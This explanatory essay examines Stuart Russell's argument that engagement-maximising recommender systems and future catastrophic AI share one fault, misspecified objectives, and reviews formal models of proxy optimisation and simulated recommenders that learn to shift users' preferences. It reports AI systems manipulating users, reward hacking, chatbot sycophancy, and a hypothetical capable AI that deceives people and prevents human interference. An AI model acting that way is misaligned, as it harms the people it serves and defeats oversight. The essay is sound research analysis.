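# Stuart Russell's argument that recommender harms and extinction risk share one cause

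## What did Stuart Russell and his Berkeley centre claim?

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the most widely used textbook in the field. Russell founded and directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which works on keeping AI systems safe and under human control. The Bennett School of Public Policy's short biography, *Stuart Russell*, also lists a fellowship of the Royal Society and the 2021 BBC Reith Lectures. For several years, Russell has argued that social media algorithms already have a serious design fault, and that the same fault in far more capable machines could lead to human extinction.

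The algorithms he has in mind are recommender systems, software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. Examples include the software behind Facebook's feed and YouTube's suggested videos. Their owners commonly train them to maximise engagement, meaning measured user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. A system's objective is the quantity that engineers build or train it to maximise. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people value. An objective is misspecified if it omits or misstates something its designers or the people affected care about.

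Russell's diagnosis starts from a definition of intelligence that AI researchers took from philosophy and economics, in which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) explained to a subcommittee that July that people supply the objectives, as when a programmer defines checkmate and writes an algorithm to pursue it, or a driver gives a navigation app a destination and the app finds the way. Russell calls this the standard model, a phrase he borrows from physics, and notes that control theory, statistics, operations research and economics all use the same approach.

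In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, Russell said that the first edition of his own textbook, in 1994, fitted all earlier work in AI into a framework of agents that maximise some measure of performance. He said he did not notice the problem at the time, which is that nobody can put everything that matters in the real world into a single measure. The book already contained examples of this problem, including an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner.

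Russell calls the harm done when a machine achieves a misspecified objective the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food. He gave an example in a World Economic Forum podcast. A machine given the task of reversing ocean acidification might find a very efficient catalytic reaction that consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Its owners can add the oxygen to the objective, but then discover that they should also have mentioned the fish, and after that the seaweed. A person sent out for coffee doesn't need such a list, because they know that the errand isn't their life's mission and may well come back to ask whether 13 euros a cup is acceptable.

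Russell's argument doesn't require a machine that hates people or is conscious of them. In a note to his Senate testimony, he dismisses film plots about machines that unexpectedly wake up. He writes that the problem is competence, just as it is for a human chess player who loses to a better program.

Two groups have a particular interest in whether he is right about social media. AI ethics critics are researchers and advocates who prioritize present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power, and doubt the focus on extinction. AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems, especially highly capable ones, from causing serious harm. If recommender harms and extinction risk both come from misspecified objectives (the shared-root claim), the two groups have a problem in common despite their other disagreements. Russell wants both present harms and extinction risk addressed.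 He signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell, Professor of Computer Science, UC Berkeley*, from December of that year, Russell (2023) prefaced his remarks on controlling future machines by saying that he did not wish to imply that anyone should neglect the harms of existing systems.

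### The four steps

The argument runs from social media to extinction in four steps:

1. Engagement is a poor stand-in for what people value.
2. The algorithm learns to make users more predictable.
3. Societies have become more polarised as a result.
4. The same fault in a more capable machine could be catastrophic.

Clickbait is the everyday evidence for step 1. getAbstract's *Human Compatible AI* summarises an interview that Russell gave to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies. It describes headlines that people tap on and then dislike. A system that counts taps records each one as a success. The systems therefore boosted such headlines, and respected newspapers started writing teasers that hide the story until the reader clicks. All this can happen without any change in the reader.

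In step 2, Russell argues that more clicks come, over time, from a sequence of content that turns the user into someone readier to click on whatever comes next. He usually presents this as a reply to the objection that the best way to get clicks is to send people things that interest them, and that there is nothing wrong with doing so. The harm he describes is a preference shift, which is a change in what the user wants rather than in what the user knows or is shown.

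On the World Economic Forum podcast, Russell explained how simple software could do this without any notion that human beings exist. The algorithm represents each person as a click history, a record of the last hundred or thousand items presented and which ones the person clicked. It learns a policy, a rule that uses this history to select the next item. Russell is describing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions bring the most reward over time. In his Senate testimony, he traced the method to a 1950s draughts program that learned to beat its author. Here the reward is clicks. If some sequences of content make users easier to predict, the policies that produce those sequences get more clicks later, and training favours them. Each nudge is tiny, but a user may receive hundreds in a day.

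The argument depends heavily on the words "over time". A system that picks whatever is most likely to get the next click gains nothing from changing the user. Russell says that the algorithms do look further ahead, because of how their makers build them. That is a factual claim about commercial products, and it could be true of some platforms but not others.

Russell himself raised a second complication, telling the Forum that moral philosophy has no good way of separating welcome changes in preferences from unwelcome ones. Reading the *Financial Times*, going to university and travelling abroad all change a person's preferences, and most people approve of all three. Brainwashing and cults change preferences too. User complaints won't settle which changes are harmful, because someone whom a feed has turned into a neo-fascist now believes that neo-fascism is right. So even if researchers showed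 that recommender systems shift preferences, they would still not know how much of that shift is harmful.

Step 3 extends the argument from individuals to politics, and Russell has explained it in two ways. In the July testimony he reasons that people with extreme views and tastes are more predictable, so an algorithm with no politics would push users towards extremes because it does better with predictable users. On the podcast he gave people a larger role. He said that the algorithms do not favour any particular opinions, but the clickbait and disinformation industries do, and they have hijacked the process to create the polarisation that suits them. Both explanations can hold at once, but they would need different evidence, because under the first, polarisation would occur even on a platform with no propagandists.

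Russell bases step 4 on a difference in ability. He told the Senate that recommender systems are "very simple algorithms". A more intelligent system could prevent human interference, acquire more resources and, if necessary, deceive people about its intentions to achieve whatever objective it had. It would not need a body or weapons to do damage, since AI systems can already send email, buy goods and services online and hire people to carry out tasks. On the podcast he called it something like a paradox that "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". A recommender that knew about human psychology and its weak points would be better at doing what he objects to.

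Each of the four steps can be true or false without the others. If feeds are full of clickbait but nobody's tastes ever change, step 1 holds and step 2 fails. An algorithm might make people predictable by settling one user on cricket and another on celebrity gossip, in which case step 2 holds but politics stays as it was. Feeds might also polarise a country without learning to change anyone, if angry posts happen to attract more clicks and so reach more people. Step 4 could be correct even if social media turned out to be harmless, because the danger from a machine that can deceive its operators does not depend on what Facebook did to its users. People could also keep control of later machines even if every charge against social media were true.

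### How firmly Russell has put it

The strength of the claim varies a good deal between occasions. In an early version, on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell* (about 2018), Russell stated as fact step 2, that the way to maximise clicks is to modify people so that they become more predictable, and said that wherever the nearest extreme or predictable point lies, "the machines will force you there". He was milder about politics, saying there was "a reasonable argument" that this, among other things, was contributing to the destruction of democracy. His main complaint in that passage was about oversight. Drug companies must show a regulator that a medicine is safe before they sell it, but nobody had asked for anything similar before a click-maximising algorithm went out to billions of people.

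Russell is blunter in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on the control of AI. He states without hedging that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind, then lists political consequences. The book uses social media to illustrate the larger problem of aligning machine intelligence with human goals, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) called a "civilization-scale problem" when the book was published. Interviewers quickly took up this example. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Stuart Russell* begins with questions about the unintended consequences of recommendation algorithms before turning to misspecified objectives in general.

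Russell gave the BBC's four Reith Lectures in 2021. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell*, he was the first computer scientist chosen to give them. In a World Economic Forum podcast recorded soon afterwards, he was much more cautious than in the book. Asked how AI drives the polarisation of ideas, he replied that "we actually don't know the answer". He said that the social media companies held the data, trillions of clicks and swipes a week, and that even Facebook's own oversight board could not see it. There was some anecdotal evidence, and researchers could analyse some data sets, which he called suggestive but not conclusive. He said that the algorithms have learnt to manipulate people, but added "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". He also thought that the polarisation was a by-product the companies had not intended.

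The World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022) is a shortened version of the same conversation. It cuts the remark that the data are suggestive but inconclusive, though it keeps the admission of ignorance and the condition about mathematical models.

Russell's testimony of July 2023 contains a cautious version of the claim and an unqualified one. The cautious version appears under "Manipulation" in a list of risks from current systems. Russell writes that recommender systems have more power over what people take in than any dictator in history. He then says that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" that they maximise engagement by learning to manipulate users into being more predictable. A note cites a single paper, from 2022, which he wrote with Micah Carroll, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan. He offers weaker support for the claim about polarisation, writing that "common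 sense suggests" that extreme users are more predictable, and so "one would expect" a more polarised population. He adds that the companies' secrecy prevents researchers from running the large experiments that would test the hypothesis, and asks Congress to give them access.

This is hard to reconcile with the sentence that opens the list, where Russell says that researchers have studied these risks "extensively". That description is fair enough for bias, the first item, on which he can cite government documents. But a few lines later he says that the decisive studies on manipulation did not exist.

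Later, after turning to general-purpose AI, Russell makes the claim without qualification. He calls recommender systems "an early example" of the King Midas problem and says that, in trying to maximise clicks or engagement, "they learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies". He drops the word "suggest" and no longer separates results from simulations from what common sense would lead one to expect. A senator who read only the earlier passage would take steps 2 and 3 as hypotheses that need data, while one who read only the later passage would think they had already happened.

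In December 2023 Russell submitted a shorter statement to a Senate forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", in which he twice presents the claim as plain fact. Among the risks that researchers have studied extensively, he lists manipulation by recommender systems that "gradually modify people's preferences and personalities" to make them more predictable consumers of content. He then repeats the King Midas sentence from July word for word, but omits the aside that very large corporations protect these algorithms. The statement's length partly excuses the lack of detail, since it draws on the July testimony and refers readers back to it several times. But someone who read only the December text could not tell that the claim had rested on models and simulations.

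Russell's confidence varies more with the subject under discussion than with the date. The two earliest versions of the claim are among the boldest, and the most careful one falls in the middle. When somebody asks him about social media itself, or when he gives it a paragraph of its own, he separates what the models imply from what anyone has observed. When he uses social media as an example to make a future danger believable, he tends to drop the qualifications. December's list of current risks does not quite fit this pattern, although manipulation gets only half a sentence there. The pattern matters for his larger argument because the passages without qualifications are the ones where the example is meant to persuade. A listener who doubts that misspecified objectives can cause a catastrophe is told, as settled fact, that they have already damaged societies.

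The Foresight Institute interview looks like another bold version of the claim, though its wording and date are somewhat uncertain. According to getAbstract's summary, social media is the plainest example of AI with the wrong goal doing damage today, and the push towards extremes is a mathematical result. Those are the summariser's words, and a summary is likely to lose a speaker's hedges. Foresight's page for the recording, *Human Compatible AI*, has an empty date field, so the interview can't be placed securely in the sequence. An undated episode of a Metis Strategy business podcast uses the same example, including the detail that the algorithms do not know that human beings exist.

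It is safest to treat the four-step argument as Russell's own, because it is less clear how far CHAI shares it. The centre published his Senate testimony on its website, but he gave it in the first person, as he did his interviews. Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan co-wrote a technical paper about preference shifts in recommender systems, but that does not commit them to the view that such systems have polarised whole societies, let alone to the step from there to extinction.

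In the ERR interview, Russell uses a newer example of a faulty product, the chatbot. The interview took place more than five years after the textbook's 2020 edition, probably in 2026, and the broadcaster's seven-point digest of it does not mention social media. Russell says developers use rewards to train chatbots to please the user, so they give the answer the person expects even when it is false. Researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Russell's objection to fixed objectives is the same as it was in 2019. One interview is not enough to show whether he has given up the recommender example or had no occasion to use it that day.

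## Why would an incomplete objective cause harm?

Step 1 is a special case of a claim Russell has made about machines in general. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the online magazine Edge, Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. He added that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

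Russell was joining a discussion of *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier dismissed the fear of runaway machines as a distraction, but he was already uneasy about recommender systems. These systems learn from choices that earlier recommendations influenced, so nobody can tell how much the data reflect taste and how much they reflect successful manipulation.

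AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes more of Russell's comment, including his worry about self-protection and resources, which belongs to step 4. The point about omitted variables doesn't depend on that worry and applies to ordinary machines. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, gave Quanta Magazine the example of self-driving cars. She said anyone on the street would ask such a car to avoid collisions. But a very safe car drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has sat behind one that stopped for something like a plastic bag.

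The word "often" in Russell's sentence is necessary. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the claim is not obviously true and tests it on an imaginary AI that makes widgets. If the designers ask for as many widgets as possible, the AI gains from controlling more and more of the world, but if they ask for only 15, it can make them in an efficient factory and leave everything else alone.

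Even the modest target can give the AI a reason to cause harm. Suppose the designers score it by −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. The expected score is then minus the variance of v, minus the squared gap between the average of v and 15. An ordinary factory can close the gap, but the AI can still raise its score by reducing the variance, which may mean adding spare capacity, controlling suppliers and removing people who might interfere. Engagement objectives usually have no target, since more viewing always counts as better. A feed designed to keep each user at twenty minutes a day would have much less reason to sacrifice everything else.

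### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, two researchers at Russell's Berkeley centre, turned his remark into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They imagine a person who can change the world only through a robot, their word for any AI agent. The person values L attributes of the world, and the person's utility, a number for how good things are, rises whenever any attribute does. Every attribute uses up some limited resource, so once the resource runs out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall.

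The person can't list everything they value, so they give the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes they value. The robot increases the proxy's value gradually until it reaches its maximum or, if there is no maximum, grows without limit. The results depend on nothing else about the robot, so they hold for any method of optimisation.

Suppose a platform has ten units of resources to split between engagement, a, and well-being, b. The true value is √a + √b, so the first few units of either are worth more than later ones. The proxy includes only a.

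| Engagement (a) | Well-being (b) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A platform that starts at (1, 9) has too little engagement, so pursuing the proxy makes people better off until engagement reaches 5. After that, each further unit does harm. Engagement rises just as steadily past 5 as before it, so an engineer who watches only that figure can't detect the harm. From (1, 9), engagement has to pass 9 before people are worse off than they were originally, whereas from (5, 5) any increase makes them worse off.

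Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two main results about this process. The first is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If any of them were higher, the robot could score better by shifting a little of it to an attribute in the proxy. This is why the platform in the example ends at b = 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that whether this outcome is bad depends on how much people mind losing the omitted attributes.

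Their stronger theorem gives conditions under which the loss of utility has no limit. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of physically possible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Under that condition, for any level of utility, however low, fully optimising a proxy that omits something eventually brings utility to that level or below, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, without compactness, someone could construct an incomplete proxy and a path for the robot that maximises the proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

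The paper gives a simpler set of conditions that guarantees compactness. The extra value from spending a little more of the resource on an attribute must never rise as the attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero. Total value and total resource use must each be the sum of the individual attributes' contributions, and the amount of resource needed to increase an attribute further must never approach zero.

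How much harm is possible depends on how low well-being can fall. In the table, it can't fall below zero, so a platform that starts at (1, 9) can lose at most 0.84 of true value. Suppose instead that well-being can go negative, that each unit below zero subtracts one from the total, and that each unit of harm frees a unit for engagement. The true value is then −5.53 at (20, −10) and about −89.5 at (110, −100), and there is no limit to how far it can fall, even though the proxy hasn't changed.

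Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a recommender system as their example. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Because user attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer builds the proxy from ad revenue and engagement quality.

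The feed starts out chronological or random, with plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. When all four are at 5, the total is 20. If the system then continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and quality reach about 7.07 each and the total falls to 14.1. In the paper's own simulation, the total also rises, levels off and then falls quickly.

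True value also eventually fell with every other pair of attributes as the proxy, including diversity and well-being, the pair a critic of social media might choose. So in this model, a company with an incomplete objective can do harm even if it picks the most high-minded measures available.

None of this uses data from a real platform. The paper's claim that engagement metrics contribute to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation comes from other work, and the theorem adds no evidence for it. The theorem describes where optimisation ends up if it goes on long enough. It doesn't show whether Facebook's feed today is at a = 3, where more engagement would do people good, or at a = 8.

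### When the proxy does no harm

The result depends on valued things competing for the same resource. If engagement and well-being each had a separate limit of 10, a platform with engagement at 1 and well-being at 9 could raise engagement to 10 without lowering well-being, and true value would rise from 4.00 to 6.16. Competition is a reasonable assumption for screen space and hours in the day. It is less obvious for accuracy, since an accurate news story need not take up more of the screen than a false one.

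The harm also depends on people getting less and less from each extra unit. If true value were 2a + b, with the same ten units to divide, it would rise from 11 at (1, 9) to 20 at (10, 0). The proxy would still ignore well-being, but maximizing it would lead to the best available outcome.

A weak optimiser may never reach the harmful part of the curve. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known examples of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, are benign, and that designers can usually fix the objective. They think it remains unclear whether situations like the one Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe are easy to avoid. In their own model, which concerns far more capable systems, limiting capability by the right amount prevents catastrophe and produces good results. In the worked example, that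 would mean making the system just capable enough to get from (1, 9) to (5, 5).

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit that such a robot is hard to build, because it would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed. This restriction can also leave the robot with no way to improve the proxy. At (1, 9) all ten units are in use, so the platform can't add engagement without changing well-being.

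The other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals. Each time, the person looks at the state of the world and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. Revision alone does not guarantee an improvement, because a wasteful robot could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The guarantee also requires an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy. The person can then build each new proxy from the attributes that matter most at that moment, and small increases in the proxy will make the person better off. At (1, 9), more engagement adds value at a rate of 0.50 per unit, against 0.17 for well-being, so engagement is a sensible proxy. At (5, 5), both rates are 0.22, and the person should switch the robot off.

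Revising the objective works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people react, and doesn't hinder their revisions. The second condition seems easy to meet for social media, since a company can retrain its feed whenever it likes. Knowing when to revise is harder, because the person has to judge how much they currently care about each attribute, including those they left out because they couldn't measure them.

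### When behaviour misstates what people want

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's designer knows that well-being matters and leaves it out anyway. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a different mistake. Their platform's only aim is to make its users happy, but it can observe only what they do. It assumes that people choose what they want, which economists call revealed preference, so it takes long sessions as a sign of happy users.

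The paper compares the platform to a party host who kindly refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill, but the host can't tell these cases apart from the empty bowl alone.

In the model, each user is a pair of decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen, while system 2 is thoughtful and looks ahead. The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and three numbers describe the content:

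- v is the average value of an item to system 2 for as long as it remains interested.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. The authors call this the span.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. They call this moreishness.

Time has a cost as well. W is the value of whatever else the user could have done instead of viewing an item.

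A session then has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once system 2 has had enough, system 1 may keep the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W in lost time. Adding the phases together gives:

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

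Moreishness reduces the benefit and increases the number of items viewed. If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app. The figures below use v = 2 and W = 1.

| Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Two of these feeds keep users for ten items. One gives users a benefit of 10 and the other gives them nothing, but a platform that records only session length can't tell them apart. If the platform tries increasingly moreish content, engagement rises until p reaches 5/6. Just beyond that point, users quit the app. When moreishness is the only thing the platform can change, the setting with the most engagement provably leaves users with zero benefit.

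Users' freedom to leave the app provides the kind of floor that limits the damage in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. But it protects them only from harms they notice and consider. Damage to a community, or to someone who never uses the app, doesn't make users close it.

Kleinberg and colleagues allow that engagement is sometimes a reasonable proxy for benefit. If moreish content is also more enjoyable, the two can rise together for a while before they diverge. They prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best content for only two reasons. The engaging content may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. The second can happen even to a user with no impulsive side.

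They also prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the greatest benefit available if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. The possible shortfall shrinks to zero as moreishness and the differences in value do. Whether a particular feed is more like salad or crisps is therefore a question of fact, which they leave open.

They suggest that a platform could survey users after their sessions to check whether those who stayed longer were happier. In the model, benefit eventually falls as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater than p. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but a platform could use them to decide how much to trust the clicks. It could also count visitors, because longer sessions and fewer visitors together suggest moreish content. Reminders to take a break offer another test, since they should make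 little difference to people who still want to be there.

This all depends on treating system 2's wishes as the person's real ones. That is easy to accept if someone regrets a lost evening, but harder if they enjoyed it and feel guilty only because they think they should. The model also assumes that users can accurately predict how much they will benefit from a visit, and that they learn nothing about the next item from the quality of the current one.

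*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes clicks and views as disproportionately reflecting fast, emotional reactions, especially when people get through a lot of content. Russell acknowledged the general difficulty when he told Quanta Magazine that human behaviour is so far from rational that it could be very hard to work out people's underlying preferences from it. This is awkward for his own proposal for safe AI, which makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about what people want.

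Users might be able to correct the misreading themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model to users who deliberately steer the algorithm by refusing some of what it offers. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but finds a favourite singer hard to turn off. Suppose this person listens to ten songs at a time by the singer but only four of calm music. To make calm music the more engaging choice, the listener must turn the singer down more than 60 per cent of the time, giving up some enjoyment each time. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead, and that others end up serving the algorithm's objective. A button that takes a click and signals strong disinterest makes steering considerably easier.

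Shirali's listener keeps the same interests throughout the session, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's person never changes what they value. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat their users as static, although they mention recent work suggesting that habit formation may play a major part in overuse. All three models support step 1 under their stated conditions, but none includes the change in tastes that Russell claims in step 2.

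## Could a recommender learn to change its users?

Step 2 claims that a recommender learns to make its users more predictable. It can learn this only if what users see changes their tastes and its training rewards it for that change. Whether training rewards the change depends on the horizon, which is how far into the future the objective counts engagement.

A short-horizon recommender estimates how likely the user is to click on each available item now, and shows the likeliest. Engineers usually build one by supervised learning, in which a model learns from past records to predict an outcome. Researchers call such systems greedy or myopic. A long-horizon recommender uses reinforcement learning to choose items for the engagement they bring over a whole visit, or over weeks. Its objective is usually a discounted sum:

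r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the engagement from the current item, r₁ the engagement from the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the current item counts. If γ is 0.99, an item a hundred steps ahead still counts more than a third as much as the current one.

Suppose a platform can show someone either suitable content or steering content. Suitable content earns an average of 0.6 clicks a round for as long as the platform shows it. Steering content earns 0.3 clicks a round for the first three rounds, because the person likes it less, and 0.9 a round after that, because it has changed the person's tastes.

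| Rounds | Total clicks, suitable content | Total clicks, steering content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 16.2 |

A system that maximises only the next click shows suitable content, because that gets an average of 0.6 clicks rather than 0.3. Over ten rounds, steering gets an average of 7.2 clicks, compared with 6.0 for always showing suitable content. Steering produces more clicks only beyond six rounds, so a system that maximised clicks over a five-round visit would not steer.

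Discounting can remove the reward for steering even if the rounds never end. With a discount factor of γ, suitable content is worth 0.6/(1 − γ) and steering content is worth (0.3 + 0.6γ³)/(1 − γ). Steering is worth more only if γ³ is greater than 0.5, which means γ is above about 0.79.

A long-horizon system can find this strategy only if it keeps trying, through the fourth round, content that steers users. If it stopped after two poor rounds, it would miss the gain.

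A short-horizon system can change people too. If steering content earned 0.65 clicks in its first round instead of 0.3, the system would show it immediately for those clicks alone, and the person's tastes would still change. This would happen even if the person then clicked less in future, whereas long-horizon training favours changes that increase later engagement. Only the long-horizon case fits Russell's wording, that the algorithm *learns* to modify people.

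### Learning to steer in a simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this behaviour "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect users' later preferences. The definition excludes accidental side effects.

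In the simulation, each of five users receives 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a separate probability of clicking on a post from each source. A "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing posts and 0.1 for the other two, while a centrist starts at 0.4 for centrist posts and 0.2 for the others. The other three users are a moderate left-wing user and two right-wing users. The recommender has data only on how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked.

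Kasirzadeh and Evans added one rule about how preferences change. Whenever a partisan sees a post from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on posts from their own side rises on average, to a maximum of 0.75. They based the rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise social media users.

They then trained a recommender by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the posts on left-wing and centrist material, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. After that it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users now liked much more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom the rule doesn't affect, got posts that suited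 their original tastes. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who weren't included in the training.

The gain from such a strategy can be large. A strong-left user whose tastes never changed, and who saw only left-wing posts, would click on 12 of the 30. Suppose eight right-wing posts were enough to bring this user to the maximum click probability of 0.75. Those eight would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

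Even so, a crude alternative did about as well as the trained recommender. It showed posts at random for the first third of the sequence and then kept to the source with the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as another reason for concern, because repeated training kept producing the tampering strategy even though a mostly harmless one earned similar rewards. In this simulated world, a platform could therefore rule out tampering with little loss of reward.

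The training method also limits the result. Basic Q-learning provably approaches the best available strategy. Industry tends to use deep Q-learning, which relies on neural networks and has no such guarantee. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided deep Q-learning because it might have settled on a good, safe strategy and missed a better one that involved tampering. A commercial system might miss a tampering strategy for the same reason.

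### What avoiding manipulation costs

In the Senate, Russell cited *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), a paper he co-wrote with Carroll, Dragan and others. It tries to measure what a recommender loses by leaving users' tastes alone. The paper represents a person's tastes and each item as directions on a circle. The match between them is the cosine of the angle, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at right angles and −1 for an item that points the opposite way.

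The simulated users start with tastes clustered around 130°. The simulation makes users choose more consistently when their tastes are near 80°, and even more consistently near 270°. Consistent users pick well-matched items more often, so those two regions offer the most engagement.

Tastes change according to a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Each user expects future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one, and tends to move towards tastes that such feeds would satisfy. Users also give some weight to their existing tastes, which slows the change.

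Carroll and colleagues trained a short-horizon recommender, with γ at 0, and a long-horizon one, with γ at 0.99. The long-horizon system moved users far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The short-horizon system did the same to a lesser degree. With a random feed, users drifted the other way, towards 80°.

To judge these changes without having to list good and bad preferences, the researchers measured how far each recommender departed from "safe shifts", changes they were willing to trust. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is the change a user would have undergone with a random feed, which they call a natural preference shift. For each recommender, they took the items users chose and calculated how well those items would have matched the same users' tastes under each safe shift.

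They also trained penalised versions of both recommenders, whose objective gave equal weight to engagement and to the two safe-shift scores. The table gives cumulative scores averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | Engagement | Match with initial tastes | Match with random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
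| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its users were choosing things they would earlier have disliked, which the engagement column alone does not show. An item at 270° scores −0.77 for someone whose tastes are still at 130°, and −0.98 for someone who has drifted to 80°.

Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight. The penalised long-horizon system got about 8 per cent less engagement than the ordinary short-horizon system. But it got 30 per cent less than the unpenalised long-horizon system, and a company already using long-horizon training would not consider that slight. The penalised short-horizon system did better than the ordinary short-horizon one on every measure, including engagement, but the researchers call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary, so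 this may be an accident of the set-up.

A real platform can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers trained a neural network to infer tastes from past choices and predict how a new recommender would change them. They had to assume they knew how people with given tastes choose between items. When they trained recommenders on this network's predictions, the penalty reduced engagement from 6.40 to 5.48, or 14 per cent.

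The network also ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the total of the manipulative system's three scores, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. For the penalised system, the estimate was 15.15 and the true figure 15.52. A company that relied on such a network to check a recommender before launch could have identified the worse system but badly underestimated how much it would change its users.

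### Why a short horizon may not be enough

Training recommenders only on the next click is an obvious precaution against their learning to change users, but it can fail, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it will later receive, as when a recommender changes its own audience. In the paper's terms, a system has an incentive if some behaviour would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method would not lead the system to that behaviour even with unlimited practice, and revealed if it would. A click predictor may have a hidden incentive to change its users, and an engineer could reveal it by altering the training for an unrelated reason.

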